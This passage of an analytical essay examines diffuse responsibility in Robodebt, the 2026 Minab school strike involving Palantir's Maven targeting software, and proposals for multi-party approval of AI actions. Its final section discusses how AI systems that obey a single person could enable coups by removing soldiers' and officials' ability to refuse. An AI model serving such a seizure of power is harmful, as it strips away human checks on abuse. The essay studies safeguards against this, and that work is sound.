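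By 3 March, 11 days later, a draft proposal for cabinet stated that no legislation was needed and did not mention averaging or any legal risk. The version that went to cabinet's Expenditure Review Committee also promised "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated". The committee approved it on 25 March as one of 51 budget proposals from Morrison's portfolio, according to *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the report of a later investigation by the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). The government expected the package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

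The proposal described the scheme differently from the brief, but the scheme itself had not changed. To make averaging lawful, Parliament would have had to retrospectively rewrite the rules under which people had already received benefits. The Royal Commission thought this would certainly have met opposition, which probably helps explain why the proposal avoided the subject.

### Warnings after the launch

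In pilots during 2015, only about 40% of the people Human Services wrote to contacted the department. It could therefore expect averaging to produce debts for most people once the system was automatic. It launched the full online version in September 2016 anyway. By 27 January 2017, the system had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those subject to it. By then the press was reporting plainly wrong debts, families receiving demands at Christmas, and a young man's suicide.

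The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government departments, began an inquiry. Social Services obtained new advice from an in-house lawyer that averaging was acceptable "as a last resort", though the advice cited no statute or case. The department gave the Ombudsman this advice but not the advice from 2014. When he pressed for earlier advice, senior officials handed it over and said that Human Services had since changed the process to let people correct the figures. This was untrue, because the plan had always let people do so.

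In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the scheme's rules accurately reflected the law. Ministers and officials then cited his report to rebut criticism from journalists, academics and a Senate committee, so the outside check made the scheme easier to defend.

Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed individual decisions, cancelled several debts because an average could not prove what someone had earned. Human Services followed the tribunal's directions in those cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. Few outsiders noticed, because the tribunal did not publish these decisions. In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz sent Social Services draft advice that the method was not permissible. Nobody acted on the advice or asked the firm to finish it.

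Two court cases ended the practice in 2019. The first led the government to ask its Solicitor-General for an opinion, and he advised in September that averaged income could not prove a debt without further evidence. In November the government stopped raising debts based on averages alone and, in the second case, accepted a court declaration that doing so was unlawful. It later repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled A$1.751 billion in debts. The scheme had more than 500,000 victims, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's press release *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

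### How the Royal Commission assigned blame

The Labor Party had promised an inquiry while in opposition and set one up in August 2022, three months after it won power. The commission issued 200 notices demanding information and 180 demanding documents. The government produced over 958,000 documents, and 115 witnesses gave evidence.

Witnesses could not, or would not, explain enough of what happened. The Robodebt Royal Commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* notes that direct evidence was so lacking that the report had to rely heavily on emails and briefs. Successive drafts of the same passage were especially useful because investigators could compare them with the emails to work out who had removed a warning and whether that person had already read the legal advice.

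This let the commission distinguish between people who had worked on the same misleading paper. Withnell knew that the scheme still relied on averaging, had read the objections and had helped to choose the wording, so the commission concluded that he had intended to mislead cabinet. It also found that Malisa Golightly, the deputy secretary who oversaw the proposal, knew it was misleading. But the official who had deleted the reference to averaging testified that Withnell or another manager had instructed him to do it. The commission could not conclude that the official or the other manager had meant to mislead cabinet.

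These judgements come close to applying Thompson's two criteria. The official who made the deletion contributed to the outcome, but the commission asked what he knew and intended before deciding how much to blame him. Holmes also blamed individuals by name, unlike the inquiry into the September 2001 attacks, which Thompson criticised.

Several witnesses offered versions of the excuses Thompson described. Two officials testified that they had not known of Social Services' legal advice, but the emails showed that one had received the department's objections and the other had drafted a reply. Others said that the plan had changed after 2014 and no longer needed new legislation. The commission found it "not credible" that anyone closely involved could have believed this, since the number of planned reviews was unchanged and the expected savings were nearly the same.

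Defenders of the scheme also argued that the government had always averaged incomes. The commission answered that officers had previously done so in limited circumstances, while Robodebt did it automatically whenever someone didn't supply other information the department accepted. Stuart Robert, a later minister, had defended the scheme in public, and the Goulburn Post reports that the commission thought his comments went "well beyond" supporting government policy.

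Morrison said in his defence that he had relied on his department. The New Daily (2023) reports that Holmes agreed the department should have warned him of possible legal problems. But he had signed a brief saying the law would have to change, and weeks later he took a proposal to cabinet saying it would not. According to Pearls and Irritations' *Ministerial responsibilities and Robodebt*, the commission found that he allowed cabinet to be misled because he did not make the obvious enquiries. Morrison rejected every finding against him as wrong and unsubstantiated.

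The government published the main report on the day it received it. Outsiders can't use an inquiry to assign blame if the government withholds the report, as happened after the missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran. But Holmes asked the government to keep one chapter sealed to avoid prejudicing any later trial. That chapter referred people to the federal police, the NACC, the public service commissioner, a lawyers' professional body and the heads of several departments.

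### Discipline and a refusal to investigate

In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission announced that 12 current and former officials had broken the public service's code of conduct 97 times between them. It named only two, Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon, who had each led the Department of Human Services during the scheme. Leon said she had acted as quickly as she could to end it.

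Discipline has little effect on officials who have already left the public service. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommended that the law allow formal disciplinary declarations against former officials and state clearly that the public service commissioner can investigate former agency heads.

In April 2024, a deputy commissioner of the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) decided not to investigate any of the six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it. Complaints followed. The NACC's inspector found that the NACC's head had declared a conflict of interest concerning one of the six but had mismanaged it through a mistake of law or fact, which the law classes as "officer misconduct". Geoffrey Nettle, a former High Court judge, reconsidered the referrals and decided in February 2025 that all six needed investigation.

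A different deputy commissioner, Kylie Kilgour, then heard 39 witnesses, including the six, in private over 35 days. The NACC published her report on 11 March 2026. Its conclusions differed from the Royal Commission's in several cases.

| Person and post at the time | Royal Commission's sealed chapter, 2023 | NACC's finding, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Withnell, general manager, Human Services | Did nothing to inform cabinet properly, though he knew of the averaging and the legal advice | Serious corrupt conduct, for intentionally misleading Social Services officials in 2015 |
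| Serena Wilson, deputy secretary, Social Services | Knowingly took part in misleading the Ombudsman in 2017 | Serious corrupt conduct, for intentionally misleading the Ombudsman |
| Catherine Halbert, senior official, Social Services | Knowingly took part in misleading the Ombudsman in 2017 | No corrupt conduct |
| Annette Musolino, chief lawyer, Human Services | Dishonestly held back legal advice in 2017 and overstated the scheme's legal basis in 2018 | No corrupt conduct |
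| Kathryn Campbell, secretary, Human Services | Knowingly involved in misleading the cabinet committee, and later tried to keep the scheme's unlawfulness from the Ombudsman | No corrupt conduct |
| Scott Morrison, Minister for Social Services | May have known that the proposal was misleading, or dishonestly avoided asking | No corrupt conduct |

The NACC did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution. It made its findings on the balance of probabilities, but a criminal court would need proof beyond reasonable doubt and could not use key admissions the two made during the investigation. Compelling officials to answer can therefore help establish what they did without making them easier to convict.

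The government then released the sealed chapter, and the Attorney-General told Parliament that every investigation arising from the Royal Commission had finished. As of March 2026, the official processes had found two people corrupt and sent nobody to trial. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026) quotes Felicity de Somerville, who had just finished maternity leave in 2017 when the scheme took A$11,500 from her bank account without warning. She called the lack of consequences "grossly disappointing but not surprising".

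### Why two inquiries disagreed about the minister

In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) welcomed the result. He again expressed sympathy for the victims but blamed officials for giving ministers wrong advice. He believes events would have gone very differently if Social Services had not withheld its view that the scheme needed legislation.

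The passages he quotes from Kilgour's report support much of this. Kilgour found that ministers were expected to rely on their departments. She blamed both departments, especially Social Services, for not telling ministers that the law had to change and for not recording this in the proposal's checklist. She also heard evidence that officers had long used averaging as a last resort when a thorough examination turned up too little information. The Royal Commission had rejected Morrison's evidence about such a practice as untrue.

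The two inquiries disagreed partly because they asked different questions. The Royal Commission asked whether Morrison had met a minister's duty to inform cabinet properly, while the NACC had to decide whether he was corrupt. A minister can fail in that duty without being dishonest. But Kilgour went further and did not accept that Morrison should have realised the proposal was misleading.

Thompson would ask whether Morrison's ignorance was negligent. Morrison's weak point is that he had been told plainly in the February brief that legislation was necessary, and simply asking why it no longer was might have exposed the problem. His best answer is that he had told two departments to resolve the legal issue and could assume, when their proposal came back, that they had. That seems a good defence against a charge of dishonesty but a weaker one against carelessness.

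### Did sharing the decision prevent anything?

Shared approval did not stop Robodebt, even though the second department's lawyers identified the flaw before the proposal reached a minister. Shared approval failed because their objection did not reach the people who could have refused the proposal. Cabinet ministers all read the same misleading document, and any ministers added to the committee would have read it too.

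Social Services had another chance on 4 March 2015, when senior staff received the draft proposal three weeks before the committee met. It's not clear that all of them understood that averaging was still part of the plan. The Royal Commission found no basis for concluding that one of them, Mr McBride, knew. Human Services had misled Social Services, which was supposed to check its work, and the NACC later found Withnell corrupt for that conduct.

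No comparison shows whether one department acting alone would have done better. A single minister who wanted the savings might well have approved the same scheme, and without Social Services there might have been no written warning. The Ombudsman's involvement is better evidence that an extra check can do harm, since his mistaken approval helped keep the scheme going for another two years.

The Royal Commission's main remedy was to recommend that every cabinet proposal state whether it needs a change in the law, and that any legal advice on that point go with it to other agencies and ministers. It also recommended that officials finish draft legal advice within three months or record why they had not. The NACC reports that the government has carried out the recommendations on budget proposals and on dealing with the Ombudsman, and it considered them sufficient to prevent the same kind of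 corrupt conduct. These recommendations address what went wrong in 2015 more directly than requiring another approval would have.

Robodebt also shows that approving an automated system only once gives little protection. Ministers approved a rule for 866,857 possible overpayments, and no official then had to approve individual debts. An agency that authorises an AI system and then lets it act on thousands of people would have the same gap. The flaw in Robodebt was easy to explain, and lawyers found it by reading the law, but they might not find a flaw in a machine-learning system that way.

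### What it took to find out who was responsible

Outsiders eventually learned in detail who had written, read and removed what, but only in July 2023, more than eight years after the committee's approval. The Royal Commission alone cost A$33.6 million, according to IPAA Queensland's *Unpacking the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2023). Disclosure also required a change of government. Labor had an interest in exposing its rivals, and Morrison accuses it of promoting a "false political narrative". Labor's motive is a reason to examine the findings carefully, but it doesn't change the content of the emails.

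Investigators made less progress where officials had only talked. Nobody took minutes when the two departments first discussed averaging in October 2014. The NACC later asked Campbell whether Golightly had told her that Social Services no longer thought legislation was necessary, and Campbell could not remember any such conversation. The Royal Commission had found that Campbell told the consultants PricewaterhouseCoopers not to deliver a report on the scheme. The NACC demanded the firm's records of any such instruction, but none of the eight documents it received mentioned an instruction.

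## The missile strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli air campaign against Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. An American analyst had noted years earlier that the site had changed, but the people who needed that information never received it. By mid-October 2026 the Pentagon had a nearly finished report on Minab but had not published it. In the Robodebt case, by contrast, a royal commission eventually published the emails that showed who had removed a warning.

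Minab also differs from the earlier cases because it involved modern AI. Staff built and vetted target lists with Maven, targeting software from the American company Palantir. Approval went through a chain of clearances, with no formal rule requiring several signatures. The public doesn't know how many people had to approve the target or which of them could have refused, and most of what it knows comes from unnamed officials who spoke to reporters.

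### How many people died

There is no final death toll. The UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, a panel of three outside experts, put it at 156 or more, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes* (2026). About 120 of the dead were children, according to *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026), a UN News article in Global Issues. American reports in March gave higher totals of at least 165 (Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*, 2026) and at least 175 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

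Iranian state media's figure of 168 has been reported in two ways. AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* gives it as the total. The UN human rights chief also gave it as the total in March, in OHCHR's *UN High Commissioner for Human Rights Volker Türk statement* (2026), which counts pupils, teachers and other staff together. But The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* says state media reported 168 children and 14 teachers, which makes 182. The larger total may come from someone mistaking the overall figure for the number of children, then adding the adults again.

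### An old record and a lost note

The school shared a block with buildings of the Revolutionary Guard's navy. Those buildings were a lawful military target, according to the legal website Just Security.

A Bloomberg investigation, citing officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review, gives the fullest account of how the school came to be on the target list. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises that investigation. Erfan writes a partisan newsletter, and the headline mentions only AI as a cause, while the article lists reliance on AI as one of three failures.

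US databases had listed the compound as a military site for years. By 2017, walls and separate entrances appear to have cut the school off from the base. A satellite image from 2018 showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. The correction had still not reached that database when the war began more than six years later.

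The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, oversees both its older target database, MIDB, and its intended replacement, MARS. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes the move from one to the other as delayed. When Bloomberg asked about this, an agency spokesperson said its assigned analysts carry out thorough analysis. That doesn't answer the criticism, because one analyst apparently noticed the change and the finding still went to the wrong place.

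Anyone who checked the target against the main database would have seen it listed as a military site, however carefully they read the entry. The wrong record had the same effect as the inaccurate slides at Minot Air Force Base and the misleading cabinet paper in the Robodebt case.

An approver could see one weakness in the Minab record, which was its age. Someone who noticed that nobody had updated the entry for years would have had a reason to look at a recent image, even without suspecting that there was a school there.

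### Warnings that commanders could bypass

The military's systems warned that the intelligence was old, according to CNN's sources. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders bypassed warnings in critical databases and approved the strikes, including the one that hit the school. Two of the sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's account of the same reporting describes repeated alerts in the Pentagon's target-development platform to re-verify the old intelligence.

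If CNN's sources are right, the alerts flagged targets that needed a new check, but a commander could override them without anyone else's approval, so the check was in effect optional. A second official with a veto could have blocked the strike until someone looked at a recent image of the target.

Warnings of this kind are less effective when they appear on many targets. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 300 of 1,000 targets carry a warning about old data, and that three of the 300 have become civilian sites. A commander who ignores every warning will be right 297 times and may come to see the warnings as unimportant. But if comparing a target with a recent image takes 20 minutes, ten analysts could check all 300 in ten hours, which is a small delay compared with the harm it would prevent.

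The military left its staff far less time to decide on targets than in earlier conflicts. Erfan reports that after an order in the last days of February for an extensive assault, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of at least one every 86 seconds. With Maven, staff did in minutes work that used to take hours.

On orders from the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon had also cut about 90% of the staff whose main job was to protect civilians, leaving fewer than 20 people. At Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs US operations in the region, the team had shrunk from ten people to one. With the invented figures above, that one person would have needed 100 hours to check the 300 targets, while the old team would have needed ten hours.

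No civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike. The old team might have missed the mistake too, if it had concentrated on other targets. But a football pitch and painted walls are easier to recognise than most errors in an intelligence file, and an official whose job was to look for civilians would have had no reason to trust the site's label.

The Minab strike shows that a wrong target could get through every one of these clearances, but nobody outside the military can say how many wrong targets they caught. The planners may have removed other schools and clinics from the list before 28 February.

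### What the staff expected Maven to do

Some CENTCOM staff reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about the Minab site, but it did not. Palantir says the software was never meant to do that check. Relying on the software in this way is a version of a problem psychologists find when two people check the same machine and each relies on the other.

This and CNN's report that commanders bypassed warnings could both be true, although they seem to conflict at first. The warnings may have concerned the age of the data in general, while the staff expected Maven to detect that this particular building no longer matched its description. The warnings may also have come from a system other than Maven.

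The Asser Institute, a Dutch centre for international law, suggests another possibility in *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran*. It says that planners who use such platforms can choose which datasets to draw on, and that the platforms include functions that flag the age of data and prompt further checks. The institute argues that if somebody fed the system outdated data, the failure was a preventable configuration error.

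| What may have happened | Whose conduct it puts in question |
|---|---|
| The system warned that the data were old, and commanders went ahead | The commanders |
| The software could have warned them, but nobody had set it up to do so | The planners who configured it, and their superiors |
| The software had no suitable check, and staff assumed that it did | The staff, and whoever trained them or decided what the software should check |

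Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. In Thompson's terms, this is the excuse from null cause, or "It's not my job." The excuse is good if the contract and the training made clear that Maven used each record without checking it, but weaker if Palantir knew that officers were treating targets on Maven's list as already checked.

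After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven to "re-review underlying intelligence to identify factors that would disqualify a target". Erfan treats this as fixing the gap that contributed to the strike. A later repair doesn't prove an earlier fault, and courts in the United States generally refuse to treat it as proof of negligence, because doing so would discourage repairs. But the new function suggests that such a check was technically possible. By November, TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) was reporting on the company's focus on civilian protection.

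Some targeting experts want software to compare each target with a public service such as Google Maps and send anything odd to a person. This could catch mistakes that another person approving the same file could not, because a public map does not repeat the errors in a military database. The Decoder reports that the Pentagon has since announced an initiative in agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

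### "Human error"

Officials began to play down the role of AI within two weeks of the strike. They told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, and that it was probably a common kind of human error in wartime. The newspaper also reported that Claude, Anthropic's language model, does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that a chatbot apparently did not play a decisive part in choosing the target.

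According to Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* (2026), former military officials and others familiar with the operation gave Semafor a similar account, in which people overlooked clear signs that the building was a school.

These statements date from March, when the formal investigation had barely started. Bloomberg's sources, who had taken part in the review, spoke in September and included excessive reliance on AI among the causes. Their account deserves more weight on this point, though it is also anonymous. The two accounts conflict less than the headlines imply. People entered the old record, failed to connect the databases, approved the target and decided how far to trust Maven, so relying on it too much is also a human error.

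Calling a mistake "human" rules out blaming the software alone, but does not establish who made it. It could have been the analyst's supervisors, the database managers, the planners or the commanders.

It is unclear whether the strike would have happened without AI. The main database described the compound as a military site long before the war, so human planners with paper lists might well have chosen it too. Maven more clearly contributed speed, but if it made a list of 1,000 targets possible in the time available, it also reduced the time anyone could spend on each one. Rules requiring senior officials to approve autonomous weapons would probably not have helped, because commanders had already approved this target.

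### A mistake about the building, not the aim

Hegseth told *60 Minutes* in March that, unlike Iran, "we never target civilians". The UN mission's report, published on 17 September, rejected the idea that the strike was an innocent accident, though it did not accuse the United States of setting out to kill children.

The mission found that the school building was the intended point of impact, ruling out a stray missile or damage from an attack on the base next door. So the mistake was in taking the school for a military building. Investigators counted seven points of detonation across the school and the base. They concluded that missiles hit the school twice, a short time apart. The first strike hit downstairs, and the second hit upstairs, where children had gone in the meantime.

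*UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) quotes the mission's view that the failure to identify the school went "beyond mere negligence" and that the United States had acted with recklessness. Negligence is failing to notice a risk that one should have noticed, while recklessness, in the usual legal sense, is knowing about a serious risk and taking it anyway. The bypassed warnings matter because a commander who has read that the intelligence is out of date can't easily claim not to have known about the risk.

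The mission has much better evidence about the missiles than about the commanders. It used satellite images, videos, munitions analysis and interviews with 73 people for the whole report, which also covered Iran's killing of protesters. In UN Geneva's *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran* (2026), the mission's chair, Sara Hossain, says that investigators had no access to Iran and that the findings captured only part of what had happened. Such evidence can establish what hit the school and how often, but establishing what American officers knew when they approved the target would require the Pentagon's records and interviews.

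The US government rejected the report. A White House spokesperson said that only Iran had committed war crimes, and the State Department dismissed the findings as not credible because they came from a body the United States had left. In the statements AP reports, neither offered a different account of the strike.

None of the reporting suggests that an official wanted to destroy a school, so we can learn little from Minab about the abuses that joint approval is supposed to stop, such as a minister spying on a rival. But if the mission is right about recklessness, the strike was worse than an error, because officers who knowingly skip a check are making a choice that a second official could object to.

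### The review that nobody ordered

Erfan reports that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the military had hit the school. Within a week, according to Cohen, the first two stages of the standard damage assessment, which establish whether a strike hit and damaged its intended target, had indicated that the US was responsible. By 11 March the New York Times had reported this preliminary conclusion. According to KTNV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165*, a person familiar with the conclusion said that CENTCOM had used coordinates from outdated DIA data.

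President Trump at first publicly blamed Iran, then said he was not certain who was responsible, and then said he would accept the results of the Pentagon's investigation. In July he told Fox News that old intelligence or an American mistake was "possible". But he doubted there could ever be a conclusive report, and suggested without evidence that images of American missile fragments might be AI-generated.

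In the third stage of the standard assessment, analysts, usually from the DIA, study all the relevant images and intelligence. Cohen's sources said the military almost always does this straight after a notable strike. As of early July, nobody had ordered it for Minab. The sources called this unprecedented, and one said the Pentagon "was in damage control".

They traced the decision to an episode about a year earlier, when the DIA assessed US strikes on Iranian nuclear sites. Its analysis contradicted Trump's claim that the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities. The leaked result angered the White House and Hegseth, and the DIA's director, General Jeffrey Kruse, later lost his job. On this account, leaders at the Pentagon and CENTCOM did not want another such assessment.

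A US official gave CNN a more respectable reason for not going ahead with the third stage. The official said the first two stages had shown that the strike needed a thorough, independent investigation, which was meant to replace the third stage, and that the two could not run at the same time. The official added that the investigators should have no ties to agencies with a role in the strike. This is reasonable, because the DIA had supplied the outdated data and would have been examining its own work. But another of Cohen's sources said both could have gone ahead. The review would not have decided who was at fault, but investigators could have used it as evidence.

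The investigation was assigned to a general from outside CENTCOM, whom the Pentagon has not named. Investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike. According to Cohen's sources, CENTCOM then restricted the details to a handful of officers, even though other commanders were still attacking Iran and might have used the information to avoid the same mistake. This kind of secrecy makes it harder to prevent similar mistakes and to determine who was responsible.

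### The unpublished report

The general reportedly submitted a first version of the report to CENTCOM in April. In early July, more than 120 days after the strike, AP (2026) noted that there was still no final account of what happened.

On 13 July, about two dozen Democratic senators wrote to Hegseth and CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, to demand the findings (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). They saw no justification for withholding an unclassified account of what went wrong and what the Pentagon was doing to prevent a repeat. Separately, more than 120 Democratic members of Congress had asked Hegseth what part AI plays in selecting targets. CENTCOM had declined to answer the same question from the press early in the investigation.

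In October Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff the report would not be released until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) and Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) also reported this. According to Crust News, the report had by then been nearly finished for months.

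Congress can do little with letters alone. A committee can subpoena documents only if its majority agrees, and the two letters came from Democrats while Republicans controlled both chambers. Australia's Royal Commission into Robodebt likewise began only after the opposition won power.

### Who could answer for the strike

*The United States' Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026) considers American accountability under international humanitarian law, the law that governs armed conflict.

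The United States itself is the easiest party to hold responsible under international law. A state is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces, so victims do not have to prove which officer approved the target. The UN mission called on the United States to compensate them in full. Thompson thought this kind of collective responsibility was not enough on its own.

Individual responsibility is harder to establish. Human Rights Watch, in *Iran* (2026), argues that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has signed but not ratified, places the duty to verify a target on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". That phrase can cover a planner, an intelligence officer and a commander at once, and the treaty does not divide the duty among them.

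A criminal case would need more than a failed duty. Commanders can be responsible for subordinates' crimes if they should have known about them and did nothing to prevent or punish them, but a subordinate must first have committed a crime, and a series of careless mistakes may not include one. The UN mission thought recklessness was enough for a war crime, but the statute of the International Criminal Court, which the United States has not joined, generally requires intent and knowledge. AP describes the mission's report as not legally binding, though international courts could eventually use it.

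American military law allows a lesser charge, dereliction of duty, which also covers neglect. A prosecutor would still have to show that a particular person had a particular duty, such as checking the age of the data. If the procedure assigned that check to no one, or if everyone assumed Maven did it, the charge would probably fail.

Thompson's criteria apply to more than crimes, and they work fairly well for distinguishing how much blame each person in this chain deserves. The analyst who recorded the change in 2019 deserves the least, unless the analyst knew targeting staff would never see the entry. The officials who ran the databases deserve more if they knew the systems did not share corrections and they had the power to connect them.

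Hegseth contributed by removing most of the people who might have objected. He may have known nothing about Minab, but someone who cuts a protective office by 90% can foresee that it will miss the kind of mistakes it existed to catch. This is Thompson's argument about negligent ignorance. Hegseth could answer that nobody has shown the old team would have reviewed the site.

On the evidence so far, the commanders who bypassed the warnings have the most to explain. They knew that the intelligence was old and could have asked for a recent image. They could argue that they had no choice, because their superiors had ordered an assault so large that it left no time for checks. That would shift some of the blame to whoever set the pace, but only if the commanders had reported that they could not check the targets in time. If they told nobody, their superiors may have believed that the checks were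 being done.

This ranking is based on anonymous accounts and could change. For example, it could depend on whether a commander saw only a general notice about old data or clicked through an alert on the Minab file.

### Secrecy or too many hands?

The US official who defended the Pentagon told CNN that the report was late because the failures went back years and involved "multiple layers of potential missteps". The official was in effect blaming the delay on the problem of many hands, which is plausible. An investigator would have to trace a database entry from before 2017, a note from 2019, staff cuts under Hegseth and decisions that officers made over a few days in February 2026, and some of the people involved have probably left.

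The number of people involved doesn't explain why a nearly finished report had to wait for an election. At Minot, four groups failed to check the missiles, yet the Air Force identified people at fault and relieved three commanders. That chain was shorter and the mistake killed nobody, so the Air Force had less to lose. But the comparison suggests that a military can assign blame along a chain of clearances when its leaders want to.

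A government at war has legitimate reasons for some secrecy. A full report might help Iran learn how the United States finds its targets. But the senators had asked for an unclassified account, and Cohen's sources said that the Pentagon and CENTCOM were restricting even basic information that the armed services had usually shared with one another.

Secrecy is therefore the better explanation of why the public has nobody to blame. The many clearances may matter more once the full report is published. It might show that a commander saw an alert about the Minab record and approved the target anyway, which would mean that the number of clearances did little to hide who was responsible. If it instead describes missteps at several levels without linking any of them to a person, that would be much stronger evidence that dividing the work had spread the blame.

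## Rules and proposals for several officials to approve AI actions

Many people handled the target in Minab, and nobody stopped it. But when a government needs many people to carry out an order, each of them has a chance to refuse. Some writers fear that AI will remove this protection, and they want rules to replace it, including a requirement that several people approve the most dangerous uses. The US military has had a rule of this kind for autonomous weapons.

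### People who can refuse

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Forethought, a research group that studies advanced AI, starts from the fact that even dictators rely on other people. Soldiers supply the force and civil servants run the government, so a leader who wants to seize power illegally has to win over many of them. If AI systems could do these jobs and obeyed one person, that person would not need to win over anybody.

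Forethought's later paper *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* gives the example of various military commanders who refused orders when President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law in December 2024. Forethought thinks their refusal probably prevented a greater catastrophe. Officials can also "slow-roll" an order by carrying it out as slowly as they dare.

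The South Korean commanders could obstruct martial law only because the President needed their units; nobody had asked them to approve it. If one soldier refuses, the government can send another, whereas an official with a veto can stop the whole action. But a government can choose, pressure or replace three approvers much more easily than an army.

As a rough calculation, suppose an unlawful order needs all of 100 soldiers, and each independently has a 5% chance of refusing. The chance that all of them obey is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If machines replace the soldiers and three officials must all approve the order, each with the same chance of refusing, it goes ahead about 86% of the time. But if the order needs only 90 of the 100 soldiers, it succeeds about 99% of the time. At that rate of refusal, the soldiers protect the public better than the three officials only if the order needs nearly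 all of them. Real soldiers also influence each other, so one refusal might lead to many more, or to none.

Quietly delaying an order is a worse safeguard than openly refusing it. An official who delays leaves no record of an objection, so outsiders can't tell whether the delay stopped a crime or obstructed an elected government's lawful policy. An official who vetoes an order and gives written reasons has to defend the decision.

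Armies still need a lot of people. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that Ukrainian and Russian strikes typically take three to six people for each small drone that hits a target. The paper treats this as a problem for software to solve, while Forethought would see some of those people as a safeguard.

### Multi-party authorisation

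Forethought's policy paper lists several ways to make it harder to use autonomous weapons against domestic opponents. One is multi-party authorisation, under which a weapon would need approval from more than one person. Others are geofencing, which stops a weapon from working outside a set area, and a limit on how much autonomous force any one person can command. The paper doesn't specify how many people would have to agree or what they would have to agree to.

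These measures could work together. For example, a drone's software might let one commander use it inside a war zone but require codes from two other officials anywhere else. Like the missile keys, the codes would physically stop one person from acting alone. A limit on the size of each commander's force would bring back some of the need to persuade people, since a plotter would have to recruit several commanders. The limit would have to be low because, as Forethought notes, coups have succeeded with just a few battalions.

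The policy paper also recommends that the government keep comprehensive logs of its AI use and treat them as federal records. Software would automatically report suspicious AI behaviour to an outside body, ideally a court like those that oversee foreign intelligence surveillance, or a congressional committee. Forethought doesn't expect AI companies to do this job, because government contracts often forbid them to retain any data. It also wants national security officials to be able to take concerns to Congress.

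Logs and automatic reports are not joint approval, because the outside body doesn't have to agree to the action. They mainly help show who was responsible. They could also prevent an abuse if the report arrived before the action, or if officials expected someone to read it.

### The Pentagon's senior review

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires several officials to approve certain weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can choose and attack targets on its own once someone switches it on. An earlier version dates from 2012. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that the policy does not ban such weapons or require a "human in the loop", a phrase many people wrongly believe it contains. The 2023 text requires designs that allow "appropriate levels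 of human judgment over the use of force".

Three officials must all approve a weapon before formal development: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. Before the military puts the weapon into use, it needs unanimous approval again, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the one for research and engineering.

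Before development, the approvers must verify seven points. The design has to leave room for human judgement, keep attacks within the intended time and area, account for risks to people and things that are not targets, and guard against failures and tampering. The approvers must also confirm that there are plans for testing and for following the department's AI ethics principles, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. Before fielding, they verify another seven points, most of which require results instead of plans. These include tests under realistic conditions, trained operators, controls that are easy to understand, and proof that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways.

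All three approvers have to verify all seven points. Specialists do the detailed work, and one working group, which includes members from the legal, testing and AI offices, supports all the approvers. If that group overlooks a flaw, requiring three approvals may add little protection, for the same reason that several crews missed the warheads at Minot.

Most of the seven points concern whether the weapon will do what its commander intends, so the review protects against accidents more than abuse. A drone that reliably attacked whomever a president named could satisfy most of the points, although the legal review might still stop it.

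Ministers approved Robodebt once, and nobody had to look at it again. The directive addresses this problem by requiring a new senior review if the military substantially changes an approved weapon's algorithms, targets or operating environment. Turning a weapon meant for enemy tanks against people in an American city should therefore require new approval. But the approvers never see individual attacks, which remain the responsibility of commanders and operators.

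### Exemptions, waivers and known use

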